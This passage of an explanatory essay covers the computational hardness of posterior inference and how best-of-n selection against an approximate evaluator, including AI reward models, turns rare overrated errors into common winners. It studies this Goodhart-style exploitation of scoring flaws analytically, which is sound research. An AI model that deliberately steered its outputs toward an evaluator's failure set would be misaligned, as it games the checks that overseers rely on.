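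Networks that people build are not random, and Gao concludes that purely random networks are a poor way to test algorithms based on treewidth.

### Easy on almost all inputs

*Report on Generic Case Complexity* (Gilman, Miasnikov and colleagues, 2007) describes a more radical way to set hard instances aside, called *generic-case complexity*. A set of inputs is *generic* if its share of all inputs up to size n approaches 1 as n grows. A problem is generically easy if some algorithm answers in polynomial time on a generic set and never gives a wrong answer. On the remaining inputs, the algorithm may take any amount of time or never stop. Levin's definition of "easy on average" is stricter about these inputs, because it requires very slow inputs to be very rare.

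Even the halting problem can be generically easy, although no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it will ever stop. Gilman and colleagues consider simple machines that read and write on a tape with a left end but no right end, and that crash if they move past the left end. A random machine moves left and right much like a random walk, and nearly all large machines crash before they enter the same state twice. An algorithm only has to run the machine until it crashes or repeats a state.

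Gilman and colleagues' algorithm for 3-SAT (SAT with three variables per clause) is even simpler. Any three variables have eight possible clauses, and no setting of the variables makes all eight true. In their encoding, almost every long formula contains all eight clauses for the first three variables. The algorithm checks for these clauses, answers "no" if it finds them, and otherwise runs forever.

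The 3-SAT problem is easy on almost all inputs because almost all formulas are unsatisfiable. The easy set contains no satisfiable formulas, so a search for them would leave that set immediately, despite its size.

### Naming the property

In their 2011 letter, Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij asked modellers to identify the inputs on which their algorithms do well. Kwisthout and van Rooij's *Bridging the Gap between Theory and Practice of Approximate Bayesian Inference* adds that modellers should define precisely what they mean by an approximation and describe the inputs using parameters, such as treewidth, that stay small in real situations.

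"Nearly right" needs a precise definition because it can mean that an explanation is almost as probable as the best one or that it closely resembles the best one, and neither implies the other.

One worked example is a search for the explanation that is most probable in the largest number of possible worlds. A world is one setting of the variables that are neither observed nor being explained. The algorithm draws some worlds at random, finds the best explanation in each and takes a majority vote. With n variables, each vote takes about cᵗ · n steps, so the treewidth t and the number of values per variable c must be small. The number of votes needed depends on the share of worlds in which the leading explanation wins. By Hoeffding's bound, if it wins in 90% of worlds, ten votes are enough to pick it with 95% confidence, but if it wins in 51%, about 15,000 are needed.

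Kwisthout and van Rooij give indirect evidence, rather than a measurement, that human beliefs have low treewidth. Limiting treewidth when learning a network from data helps prevent overfitting, and human learning also seems to avoid overfitting.

The company with too many designs is in a better position because its engineers can inspect the evaluator's network and look for a decomposition of small width. But the votes may be more lopsided for some designs than for others, and an optimizer's designs may not produce the clear majorities that the engineers' own designs do. The other explanations for easy inference also rest on assumptions about which inputs arrive.

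### One peak is not always enough

People who use Markov chain Monte Carlo have traditionally worried about posteriors with several peaks, because the sampler can get stuck near the wrong one. Theorists have proved that many standard samplers converge in polynomial time, even with a large number of parameters, if the posterior is *log-concave*, meaning that its logarithm curves downwards everywhere, like that of a bell curve. A posterior can have a single peak without being log-concave, and these proofs don't cover that case.

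*On free energy barriers in Gaussian priors* (Bandeira, Maillard et al., 2022) shows that a density can rise all the way to its peak and still have a shell of low probability around that peak. This can happen because a region's probability depends on both its density and its volume. In D dimensions, the volume within a distance r of a point grows as rᴰ, so with 100 parameters, halving the distance shrinks the volume by a factor of about 10³⁰. Near the peak, the density can be high enough to make up for the tiny volume, so that nearly all the probability is there. Far away, the density is low but the volume is immense. A shell between these two regions can have much less probability than either.

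A sampler that takes small steps must pass through this shell to reach the peak, and in the long run it visits regions in proportion to their probability. If it starts at a typical point of the outer region, its chance of reaching the peak within k steps is at most k times the ratio of the shell's probability to the outer region's. If that ratio is 10⁻¹², its chance of getting there within a million steps is at most one in a million.

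Bandeira and colleagues prove that this can happen in regression models where the number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of observations. From some starting points, two popular samplers with small step sizes need a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Until then, their output is not a usable sample from the posterior, though a stuck sampler can look as if it has converged. The failure is purely computational, because the model is correct and the prior is centred on the true parameters.

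Bandeira and colleagues constructed the regression function for this purpose, and they did not prove that every starting point is bad. Samplers that make long jumps might also escape. In simulations of supercooled liquids, one such sampler reached states that small-step methods could not. However, Bandeira and colleagues know of no proof that long-jump samplers would be fast on their examples.

Earlier guarantees for regression models of this kind assumed a starting point near the true parameters, and the new examples show that this assumption is, at least in principle, necessary. A statistician with a good first guess may never run into the problem, but an evaluator that runs a sampler from scratch needs a good first guess for each candidate.

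## When typical inputs are already hard

If the assumptions behind modern cryptography hold, some models typically generate data whose posteriors no efficient algorithm can approximate. This can happen without an optimizer or a mistaken prior, because the data come from the model itself and the evaluator knows the model exactly.

### One-way functions

A *one-way function* is easy to compute but hard to invert on typical outputs. The traditional candidate is multiplying two large primes, because finding the primes from their product seems to take far longer than multiplying them. An algorithm trying to invert a function f is given f(s), where s is a random string of n bits, and succeeds if it finds any string that f maps to the same output. If f is one-way, every efficient algorithm's chance of success shrinks faster than 1/nᶜ for any constant c.

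Any such function gives a very small Bayesian model, in which the hidden variable s has a uniform prior and the evidence is f(s). Generating a pair (s, f(s)) takes n coin tosses and one run of f. But the posterior after seeing an output z is uniform over the strings that f maps to z, so drawing even one sample from it means inverting f. Inference is hard for nearly every output this model generates, whereas in Cooper's construction somebody has to choose a difficult formula.

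A single score can be just as hard to estimate. Suppose that f never maps two strings to the same output, and that a design described by f(s) is worth 100 if a randomly chosen group of bits in s contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin proved in 1989 that no efficient algorithm can predict which score a design gets noticeably better than a coin toss. The average error of any efficient evaluator is therefore about 50 points or more, which is not noticeably better than giving every design a 50.

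Andrew Yao showed in 1982 how to turn a function that is hard to invert on only 1% of its outputs into one that is hard to invert on almost all of them. The new function applies the old one to many independent strings and returns all the outputs. With a thousand strings, a method that inverts each output separately with 99% probability recovers all the strings only about once in 23,000 attempts. Yao's theorem also covers algorithms that work on the outputs jointly.

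Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also show that P and NP differ, which was still an open question in December 2026, as Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* explains. Researchers trust particular functions largely because many attempts to invert them have failed. That record has recently become less reassuring. The newsletter *AI* (Parekh, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the US National Security Agency called for immediate upgrades after AI companies privately disclosed previously unknown weaknesses in current encryption. Government agencies added that they saw no immediate and widespread threat. Breaking one encryption system rules out one candidate, but other functions may still be one-way.

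### From one function to every generator

The pair (s, f(s)) is a single example, but a 1990 theorem by Russell Impagliazzo and Levin covers every model that a computer can run forward. In any efficient randomized program, the random bits r determine everything that happens in the run, including any hidden variables. For a Bayesian network, r fixes the value of every variable, and the program's output y consists of the observed ones.

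*Universal extrapolation* is the ability to take a typical output y of any such program and draw r almost uniformly from the random strings that lead to y. This is posterior sampling with y as the evidence. Universal extrapolation is possible if and only if one-way functions do not exist, a theorem that Chakraborty, Hulett and colleagues (2026) use in *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions*.

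More precisely, let M be the program and N the algorithm that tries to run it backwards. For any polynomial p, some efficient N makes these two distributions differ by at most 1/p(n):

(r, M(r)) and (N(M(r)), M(r))

The difference between the two distributions is the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to any one event. The guarantee is an average over outputs, so N may be badly wrong on a small share of them. In the strict version of the theorem, N also needs to work for only infinitely many input lengths, not all of them.

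One direction of the proof is immediate, because if f were one-way, extrapolation with M = f would invert it. For the other direction, if one-way functions don't exist, some algorithm can find a string r that leads to y for a typical y, but a posterior sample has to be chosen at random from all such strings. Hashing solves this. Suppose 2ᵏ strings lead to y. The sampler chooses a random rule that gives every string a k-bit fingerprint, picks a fingerprint at random, and searches for a string that leads to y and has that fingerprint. On average one string qualifies, so picking the fingerprint at random comes close to picking the string at random. The search is feasible because the program that prints y along with a fingerprint is also efficient, so some algorithm inverts it too. If k is unknown, the sampler can try long fingerprints first and shorten them until it finds a string.

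Impagliazzo proved in 1992 that estimating the probability of a given output, which is the denominator in Bayes' rule, is also possible on typical outputs exactly when one-way functions do not exist.

So if one-way functions don't exist, efficient inference on typical data requires none of the special conditions in the last section. Some efficient algorithm would sample from the posterior even if the network were dense and deterministic, with many separate peaks, and the evidence had a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. If one-way functions do exist, then for at least some models no efficient algorithm can sample from the posterior on typical data, though the theorem doesn't establish whether a given medical network is one of them.

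"Typical" here means typical of the model. When the model is wrong, real data may look quite unlike anything it would generate, and extrapolating from typical inputs then gives no guarantee about that data. A bad prior can therefore make the computation fail, as well as make the exact posterior misleading.

### A prior over images

*Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (Gupta, Jalal and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for diffusion models, which many people use as priors, unlike cryptographic functions. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. At each noise level, a neural network estimates the *smoothed score*, the direction in which the log probability of a noisy image rises fastest. If these estimates are accurate, sampling from the prior provably takes polynomial time.

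To reconstruct an MRI scan or fill in a missing part of a photograph, a program needs images that also fit a measurement,

y = Ax + noise

where x is an image of d numbers, A is a known matrix and y contains m numbers, with m less than d. There was reason to expect this to be feasible. Without smoothing, Bayes' rule gives the score of the posterior as the sum of two known terms, one from the prior and one from the measurement. But the smoothed scores that make diffusion fast don't add up in this way.

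An image with s in one half and f(s) in the other, where the measurement reveals only f(s), may not be the counterexample it appears to be. Many different pairs blur together at intermediate noise levels, and it isn't clear that any network of reasonable size could compute the smoothed score there. The difficulty might then lie in representing the prior instead of in conditioning on the measurement.

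Gupta and colleagues avoid this problem by hiding f(s) in the fine structure of the numbers. Each bit of s shifts one coordinate far to the left or right. Each bit of f(s) controls another coordinate, which follows a bell curve restricted to evenly spaced points. These points are multiples of some small ε if the bit is 1, and are shifted by ε/2 if it is −1. A moderate amount of noise blurs both distributions into the same smooth bell curve, so f(s) disappears and the score is easy to compute. With less noise, the first half of the image reveals s, and the score is again easy to compute because f(s) can be computed from s. The two noise ranges overlap, so a network of polynomial size can handle every noise level.

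The measurement gives the second half of the image with noise much smaller than the gaps between the teeth. It therefore reveals f(s), and a posterior sample has to contain s.

If one-way functions exist, this construction works for any m between d^0.01 and d/2, with measurement noise of order 1/log² d. Posterior sampling then takes more than polynomial time, even if the sampler only has to succeed on 90% of measurements, and success only requires 90% of its samples to match true posterior samples to within a distance of 0.1. A sampler that met this standard would invert f at least a quarter of the time.

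Rejection sampling is nearly optimal in general. For a fixed failure rate, its running time is a polynomial in d times (c/β)ᵐ, where β is the noise level and c is a constant. On the hard instances, this is about 2^(m · log log d), up to constants. If some one-way function takes exponential time to invert, every algorithm needs time exponential in m. The two exponents differ by a factor of log log d, which is about 2.6 for an image with a million numbers.

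That last bound depends on a stronger assumption, which fewer functions might now satisfy. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced an AI-generated disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, as The Standard reported in *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). The hypothesis was that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. OpenAI's algorithm takes less than exponential time, and the proof checker Lean confirmed a slightly weaker time bound that still disproves the hypothesis, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*. If a circuit of size proportional to m can compute f, then inverting f is a 3-SAT problem with a number of variables proportional to m, so f can't be exponentially hard to invert. Functions that need larger circuits could still be exponentially hard to invert. The main theorem is unaffected, because it needs only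 that inversion takes more than polynomial time.

In this example the prior is correct and the network represents it well, so the failure is purely computational. But no real collection of images is known to encode a one-way function. Gupta and colleagues concede that their distribution is not very "nice" and that people run approximate samplers every day with decent results. They conclude that any theory of why these samplers work must assume something about the data.

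### What makes sampling feasible again

Two papers from 2025 show what one has to assume or give up. Both combine Langevin dynamics, a sampler that repeatedly takes a small step in the direction of the score and adds a little random noise, with *annealing*, which starts with an easier target and gradually changes it into the desired one.

*Posterior Sampling by Combining Diffusion Models with Annealed Langevin Dynamics* (Xun, Gupta and Price, 2025) assumes that the prior is log-concave. Its algorithm draws an image from the prior and at first treats the measurement as very noisy, so that almost any image fits. It then lowers the assumed noise in stages, running Langevin dynamics at each one. Because every stage starts close to its target distribution, the algorithm evaluates the network only on images like those the network was trained on. The algorithm runs in polynomial time and tolerates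 larger network errors than ordinary Langevin dynamics does.

The distribution of photographs is not log-concave. Under a log-concave prior, the average of two images can't be less plausible than both of them, but the average of two portraits is a double exposure, which is less plausible than either. A second theorem therefore requires the prior to be nearly log-concave only around the true image, but it also requires a rough estimate of where that region is. An older reconstruction method can often supply this estimate. If the estimate is good enough, the algorithm recovers the image with at most twice the lowest error that any method could achieve, even with unlimited computing time.

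This is consistent with the hardness theorem. In a simplified version of the hard example, where s consists of zeros and ones, rounding any estimate within a distance of 1/3 of the true image gives s, so finding the estimate is as hard as finding s. Xun and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of posterior sampling may lie entirely in finding such a rough estimate. If so, an evaluator needs an independent way to find one. Older methods provide this for MRI scans but not for one-way functions.

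*Efficient Approximate Posterior Sampling with Annealed Langevin Monte Carlo* (Parulekar, Rout and colleagues, 2025) assumes much less about the prior and proves a weaker guarantee. Its algorithm runs in polynomial time and samples from a distribution close to the posterior for a slightly blurred version of the prior. That distribution is also close to the true posterior in *Fisher divergence*, which compares the scores of two distributions.

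Fisher divergence is sensitive to the shape of each peak but hardly at all to how much probability each peak has. For example, a prior might have two equally likely clusters, centred at (0, 0) and (20, 20), each with a variance of 1 in both directions. If a measurement of the second coordinate with a noise variance of 31 gives 0, the first cluster should have more than 99% of the posterior probability. But under a bound that Parulekar and colleagues derive, a distribution that splits the probability equally between the clusters would still have a Fisher divergence of less than 10⁻¹⁰ from the correct posterior. The guarantee about the blurred prior is meant to prevent this kind of mistake.

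It can do so only if the blurring leaves the relevant information intact. Parulekar and colleagues illustrate this with a prior made of several vertical bars, two of which have gaps. The measurement gives a height at which those two bars are empty, so they should get very little of the posterior. High noise hides the gaps, and by the time the noise is low enough to show them, the sampler has usually settled on one bar and can't cross to another. In the paper's experiment, the two bars did get less weight than the others. In the one-way function example, though, blurring removes f(s) completely. The posterior for the blurred prior is then uniform over all strings, so the algorithm meets its guarantee by returning a random s.

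When reconstructing a photograph, a plausible image that fits the measurement may be good enough, but the company's evaluator needs the posterior weights of the hypotheses. If a design is excellent under one hypothesis and dangerous under another, its score depends mainly on those weights.

### Problems built around a known answer

Computing f(s) from s takes one run of f, but anyone who receives only f(s) has to invert f to recover s. So whoever builds an instance around a known answer doesn't need to be able to solve the problem the evaluator faces. Theorists call such an instance *planted*.

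In the earlier example, a design is worth 100 or 0 depending on a group of bits in s. A dishonest supplier could pick only strings that make the design worthless and submit f(s) for each. An evaluator with unlimited computing power would score them all 0, but an efficient one can't tell them from valuable designs and scores them all around 50. If s were random, half of the errors would favour the company, but the supplier has made all of them go against it. An optimizer that learns only from scores doesn't have this advantage, since it doesn't start from s.

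Planted problems also occur outside cryptography. In *Computational bottlenecks for denoising diffusions*, Montanari and Vu (2026) study a pattern hidden in a large matrix. They choose k of n positions, put 1/√k or −1/√k in each at random, and fill the rest with zeros. They then multiply each entry by every entry, including itself, to get an n × n matrix. With n = 10,000 and k = 1,000, a million of the matrix's hundred million entries are 0.001 or −0.001, and the rest are zero. A computer can generate such a matrix quickly. After random noise is added to every entry, the best estimate of the original matrix is its posterior mean. For some combinations of sparsity and noise, a widely accepted conjecture implies that no efficient algorithm comes close to the accuracy of that estimate.

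A diffusion model learns to generate data by learning to remove noise, so this gap can ruin its samples. Montanari and Vu prove that, if the gap exists, some efficient denoisers are almost as accurate as any efficient denoiser can be but still generate matrices from a completely wrong distribution. Every near-optimal denoiser that meets certain smoothness conditions fails in the same way. A nearly optimal training error therefore does not guarantee correct samples.

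The failure depends on how one represents the problem. A diffusion model works well if it first generates the list of n numbers and then multiplies them out. But this approach requires knowing that the list exists, and finding such hidden structure from data can itself be hard.

### Does worst-case hardness imply typical hardness?

All of these results assume more than worst-case hardness, because nobody knows how to derive typical hardness from P ≠ NP alone. Impagliazzo's five worlds, which include the Heuristica described in the first section, classify the possibilities. The last column of the table follows from universal extrapolation.

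| World | What is true there | Posterior sampling for typical data from an efficient model |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | Efficient algorithms solve every NP problem | Feasible |
| Heuristica | NP is hard in the worst case but easy on average | Feasible |
| Pessiland | Some NP problem is hard on average, but there are no one-way functions | Feasible |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key cryptography does not | Infeasible for some models |
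| Cryptomania | Public-key cryptography exists, so strangers can agree on a secret over an open line | Infeasible for some models |

In Pessiland, a schoolteacher can easily find problems that the young Gauss can't solve, but the teacher can't produce the solutions either. In Minicrypt, the teacher can pick an answer first and then pose a problem with that answer that Gauss can't solve. The teacher can do this because Minicrypt has one-way functions and Pessiland doesn't, and hard instances with planted solutions exist only if one-way functions do.

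Hard problems are common in Pessiland, but an evaluator there could therefore still compute approximate posteriors for typical data from its own model. Inference could be hard on evidence from another source, even if an efficient program generated that evidence.

To derive typical hardness from worst-case hardness, theorists would have to rule out Heuristica. The most important step so far is a 2021 theorem by Shuichi Hirahara about the polynomial hierarchy, which contains NP. If every problem in the hierarchy is easy on average for every samplable distribution, then some algorithm solves each of them in the worst case in time 2^(O(n/log n)), where n is the input length in bits. For n = 1,000, n/log n is about 100, so the bound is far below 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps but still far from polynomial. Equivalently, if some problem in the hierarchy takes nearly exponential time in the worst case, then some problem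 in the hierarchy, though not necessarily in NP, is hard on average for some samplable distribution.

The proof is about the lengths of programs. Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity*, explain that if the hierarchy is easy on average, an algorithm can decide any instance x in time roughly

2^(Kᵗ(x) − K(x))

Here K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x, and Kᵗ(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x within a polynomial time limit t. The time-limited programs may use random bits and call a solver for problems in the hierarchy. A typical random string can't be printed by a program much shorter than itself, so the two lengths are nearly equal and the algorithm is fast. The algorithm can be slow on x only if some short program prints x but takes a very long time to do it.

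In October 2026, Goldberg and colleagues linked the hierarchy's average-case and worst-case hardness to two versions of one task. The task is to separate strings that have a short program running in time t from strings that have no program nearly as short, even with a longer time limit. In the first version, the longer limit is much larger than t, such as t², and an algorithm exists exactly when the hierarchy is easy on average. In the second, the longer limit is only t plus a polynomial in the length of the string, and an algorithm exists exactly when the hierarchy is easy in the worst case. If t is a million steps, the longer limit might be a trillion steps in the first version and two million in the second. The missing step is to show that if the first version has an algorithm, so does the second, which is equivalent to ruling out Heuristica for the hierarchy.

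Goldberg and colleagues also prove that the usual methods will not be enough. Many arguments in complexity theory stay valid if every algorithm gets access to the same extra source of answers, called an *oracle*. With a suitable oracle, the first task is easy and the second is hard, so a successful proof has to include a step that fails when algorithms have access to an oracle. Ruling out Heuristica for NP is at least as difficult, because it would also settle the question for the whole hierarchy.

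Cryptography makes it possible to go from worst-case to typical-case hardness. Ilango and Lombardi (2025), in *Cryptography Meets Worst-case Complexity*, use *indistinguishability obfuscation*, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two equally large programs that do the same thing. Suppose a circuit outputs 1 on exactly one input, say 101. We can pick a random string, say 011, and build a new circuit that flips the input bits wherever the string has a 1 and then runs the old circuit. The new circuit outputs 1 only on 110. Once scrambled, it looks just like a scrambled program that simply tests for a random string. An algorithm that can find the special input of typical programs of that kind will therefore find 110, and flipping the same bits back gives 101, so the algorithm can be used to solve even the hardest circuit.

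An older theorem by Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani reduces SAT to the case of a single solution, so this method covers SAT in general. Ilango and Lombardi show that if solving SAT takes nearly as long as trying every assignment in the worst case, and strong enough obfuscation exists, then some one-way functions are about as hard to invert as a function can be. But all known constructions of obfuscation rest on assumptions that already make NP hard on average, so the result helps show how hard typical instances can be but does not rule out Heuristica.

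Chakraborty, Hulett and colleagues instead assume that zero-knowledge proofs exist. These proofs convince a verifier that a statement is true and reveal nothing else. By definition, they must have a *simulator*, a program that produces realistic-looking proofs without being given evidence that the statement is true. If there were no one-way functions, universal extrapolation could run the simulator backwards to find random bits that fit a genuine setup, then read off the proof those bits produce. The verifier would accept such proofs more often for true statements than for false ones, which would give an efficient method for NP problems. So one-way functions exist if NP is hard in the worst case (in a slightly strengthened sense) and has zero-knowledge proofs of a certain simple form, even quite error-prone ones.

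Worst-case hardness alone does imply a weaker result. For every efficient algorithm for an NP-hard problem, an efficient program can generate a distribution of inputs on which that algorithm often fails, although another algorithm may do well on the same distribution.

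## How selection turns rare errors into common ones

An evaluator that is accurate on the base distribution may be inaccurate on the designs that win a search. But if the posterior is exact and the prior is correct, picking the highest-scoring design does no harm, however many candidates there are.

### Why an exact posterior survives selection

Suppose the optimizer submits candidates x₁, …, xₙ, whose values U₁, …, Uₙ nobody knows yet. The evaluator gives candidate i the score

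sᵢ = E[Uᵢ | D, x₁, …, xₙ]

and the company builds the candidate with the highest score. Let k be that candidate's number. Anyone who has the data and the candidates can compute all the scores and so work out k. Given the data and the candidates, k is therefore a fixed number, and

E[Uₖ | D, x₁, …, xₙ] = sₖ

A winning candidate with a score of 80 has a true value of 80 on average, whether the optimizer compared it with two other candidates or two million. This holds even if the optimizer uses earlier scores to guide its search, because those scores also depend only on the data and the candidates.

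The score in the running example, E[U | x], conditions on a single candidate. It equals sᵢ if the other candidates provide no evidence about how well x will do.

The result may seem surprising, because people who pick the best of several estimates are usually disappointed. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). In their illustration, quoted in the online entry *Optimizer's curse*, three alternatives are all worth zero. Each estimate is right on average but has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who takes it at face value overestimates the chosen alternative by 0.85 on average. With 30 alternatives the gap would be about 2.

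Those estimates leave out the prior. Suppose instead that the true values also vary, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Bayes' rule then halves every estimate, so the same alternative still wins. The highest of three raw estimates averages 1.20, but its posterior expectation and its true value both average 0.60, so there is no disappointment on average. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by an author of a similar paper from 2007, notes that both papers use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, in which the data also inform the prior's own parameters.

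In 1994 the statistician Philip Dawid drew attention to the apparent paradox that a Bayesian posterior for a drug is the same whether the statistician chose the drug in advance or picked it for its impressive result. Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, simulated trials of ten drugs, with a variance of 1 for the true effects and 4 for the measurement errors. Senn recorded a random drug in 500 runs and the drug with the best result in another 500. By Bayes' rule, the expected true effect is 0.2 times the measured one. The fitted slopes were 0.19 for the random drugs and 0.20 for the winners, so selection made no real difference.

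The proof fails if the choice depends on something relevant that the evaluator can't see. In *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, Senn (2013) describes someone who takes 200 measurements of one drug, splits them at random into ten groups of 20, and uses only the highest group mean. The other nine groups contain information about the same drug, so an evaluator that treats the highest mean as the mean of an ordinary sample of 20 will be too optimistic.

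### How much selection can magnify an error

An approximate posterior has no such guarantee, because its scores are not the conditional expectations the proof relies on. The damage depends on how much more often the designs the optimizer selects fall in the failure set than ordinary designs do.

A candidate's *density ratio* is how many times more probable it is after selection than under the base distribution. In *best-of-n* selection, the optimizer draws n candidates independently from the base distribution and keeps the one with the highest score. Let A be any set of candidates with base probability p. The winner can be in A only if at least one of the n draws is, so

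P(winner in A) ≤ 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ np

No density ratio can therefore exceed n, whatever the evaluator does.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact probability that a particular candidate is selected as the highest-scoring of n random draws. If no two candidates have the same score, this probability is Fⁿ − Gⁿ, where F is the probability that a single draw scores no higher than the candidate and G is the probability that it scores strictly lower. Selection multiplies the probability of a rare candidate near the very top of the ranking by almost n. With n = 64, it multiplies the probability of a rare candidate in the middle of the ranking by about 7 × 10⁻¹⁸. In the paper's simplest example, there are only two candidates, each with probability one half, so selection can at most double the better one's probability.

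If the failure set has a probability of 10⁻⁸, the bound implies that the best of 10,000 candidates comes from it at most once in 10,000 searches. But an evaluator can be very accurate on average and still have a much larger failure set.

Suppose the true values of designs follow a standard normal distribution, and the evaluator scores every design correctly except those in a failure set with probability 10⁻⁴. Designs in this set have a mean true value of 0, but the evaluator scores each of them 10. (If the "true value" is the score that an exact posterior would give, the error is entirely computational.) The average error is 10⁻⁴ × 10 = 0.001, and the correlation between score and true value is 0.995.

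An ordinary design has almost no chance of reaching 10, so the optimizer selects a design from the failure set whenever it draws one. With n = 10,000, the probability of drawing at least one is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁴)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 63%.

| Candidates | Winner comes from the failure set | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1% | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 3.9 | 2.9 |
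| 10,000 | 63% | 7.7 | 1.4 |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 10.0 | 0.0 |

Searching helps up to about a thousand candidates. After that, the true value falls while the score keeps rising, and at 100,000 the company would do about as well picking a design at random.

In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) prove that reducing the average error doesn't remove this problem. For any ε, however small, they construct a case with a root-mean-square error proportional to √ε in which selecting from n candidates picks the wrong one with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. The number of candidates needed to make failure likely grows only as 1/ε.

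Researchers often measure how far selection moves a distribution by the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of the density ratio. Beirami and colleagues prove that for best-of-n it is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 8.2 for 10,000 candidates. Failures can rise from one in 10,000 to 63% within that bound. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds a family of such measures. The strictest depends on the largest density ratio instead of the average, and its bound is log n, which matches the factor of n above.

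Failures of this kind can come from ordinary sampling, even with a perfect model. Suppose each design has its own improbable hypothesis, with a posterior probability of one in a million, under which its value is 1,000 higher. This adds 0.001 to the design's exact score. The evaluator gets the rest of the score right, but estimates this addition by averaging over 100 hypotheses drawn from the exact posterior. It nearly always misses the improbable one, and its score is then 0.001 too low. For about one design in 10,000, it draws that hypothesis once and adds 1,000/100 = 10. The average error is exactly zero, but the highest-scoring of 10,000 designs is one of these overestimated ones 63% of the time.

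### Errors that a search can tolerate

A much larger average error can do much less harm. Suppose the evaluator adds an independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 1 to every score. Its average absolute error is about 0.8, roughly 800 times as large as in the failure-set example, and the correlation between score and value is only 0.71. The highest-scoring design's score is on average twice its true value. But that true value still averages 2.7 when the design is selected from 10,000 and 3.1 when it is selected from 100,000, compared with 1.4 and 0 for the nearly perfect evaluator in the failure-set example.

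The effect of selecting for high scores depends on how quickly very large errors become rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies the highest-scoring candidates when each score equals the true value plus an independent error. If values and errors are both Gaussian, value and score stay positively correlated among these candidates, although the correlation slowly falls towards zero as selection becomes stricter. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and errors are exponential, the average value of the top candidates levels off, and further search neither raises nor lowers it.

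Errors that follow a power law are worse, because the average value of the chosen design rises at first as selection gets stronger, then drops back to what a random choice would give. A power-law error that exceeds some level tends to exceed it by a wide margin, and the margin grows with the level. If the probability density of an error of size x falls as x^−3.5, errors above x exceed it by two thirds of x on average. Among designs that score at least 10, those worth 0 therefore have a higher average score than those worth 1. A design worth 1 needs an error of at least 9 to get there and scores 16 on average, while a design worth 0 needs an error of at least 10 and scores 16.7 on average.

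El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb for such errors. With a correlation of 0.99 between score and value, selecting less than the top 14% can be counterproductive. Safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. However, if exceptionally good designs are more common than exceptionally large errors, the top scores are an excellent guide to value.

These results assume that the size of the error is unrelated to the quality of the design. El-Mhamdi and Hoang drop that assumption and construct a case in which the average value of the top candidates falls without limit. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that even when errors are Gaussian, if their spread is widest for designs of one particular value, the winners of a long enough search approach that value. If bad designs have the noisiest scores, search does worse than picking at random. In one simulation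 where this happened, the evaluator still had a ranking accuracy of 83%.

An evaluator that is hard to fool on typical designs could belong to any of these cases. If inference is easy on average, that limits how common the errors are, but not how large they are or which designs have them.

### What a benchmark misses

Suppose the company tests the evaluator on 10,000 designs from the base distribution and finds no failures. If the failure set has probability p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. This equals 0.05 when p ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁴, so at 95% confidence the tests rule out only failure rates above about three in 10,000. The evaluator in the earlier example, with a failure rate of one in 10,000, would pass this test 37% of the time.

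A search through 10,000 new designs has the same chance of missing the failure set as the benchmark did. With a failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, that chance is 5%, so the search finds the failure set 95% of the time. Under the bound np, a failure rate below 10⁻⁶ keeps the risk below 1% for the best of 10,000 designs. Establishing such a rate at 95% confidence takes about three million tests without a failure. Each test also needs a correct score for comparison, which the company may not have for a large model.

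Gui and colleagues prove a more general version of this. Take two evaluators whose scores are equally informative except in the top fraction δ of the ranking. The average true values of their winners can differ by at most

(highest possible value − lowest possible value) · (1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ)

For δ = 10⁻⁴, that is 1% of the range for the best of 100 candidates and 63% for the best of 10,000. Searching 100 candidates therefore reveals almost nothing about a defect in the top ten-thousandth. In their simulations, the winners kept improving up to 512 candidates under one kind of heavy-tailed error, although in theory the improvement must eventually reverse.

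They also looked for reversals in real systems, using 13 reward models, which are neural networks trained to score answers. They tested each model on five tasks, with 32 answers to each question. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the four highest-scoring answers were correct at least as often as the average answer. All six exceptions were in code generation. In the worst one, picking the highest-scoring of 32 programs gave a correct program 17 percentage points less often than picking one at random.

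Ordinary ranking accuracy over all the answers predicted where limiting the search would help, and it did so nearly as well as a measure of the top scores. So a conventional benchmark can detect some of these problems. However, 32 answers per question are too few to show what a search through 10,000 would select. The reward models also do not approximate any stated posterior, so their errors may come as much from what they learned as from a shortage of computation.

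### The direction of the error

This assumes that the errors raise scores. If the evaluator gave every design in the failure set a score of −10, none of them would win. The company would lose one potential winner in 10,000, and the best of 10,000 designs would still be worth about 3.85 on average. An errorless heuristic that answers "don't know" has the same effect if the company rejects the designs that get that answer.

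An instance has to be both hard and overrated to do harm through selection. The one-way-function designs in the last section are impossible to tell apart efficiently, but if the evaluator gives all of them a 50, the optimizer will still favor a design that gets an 80.

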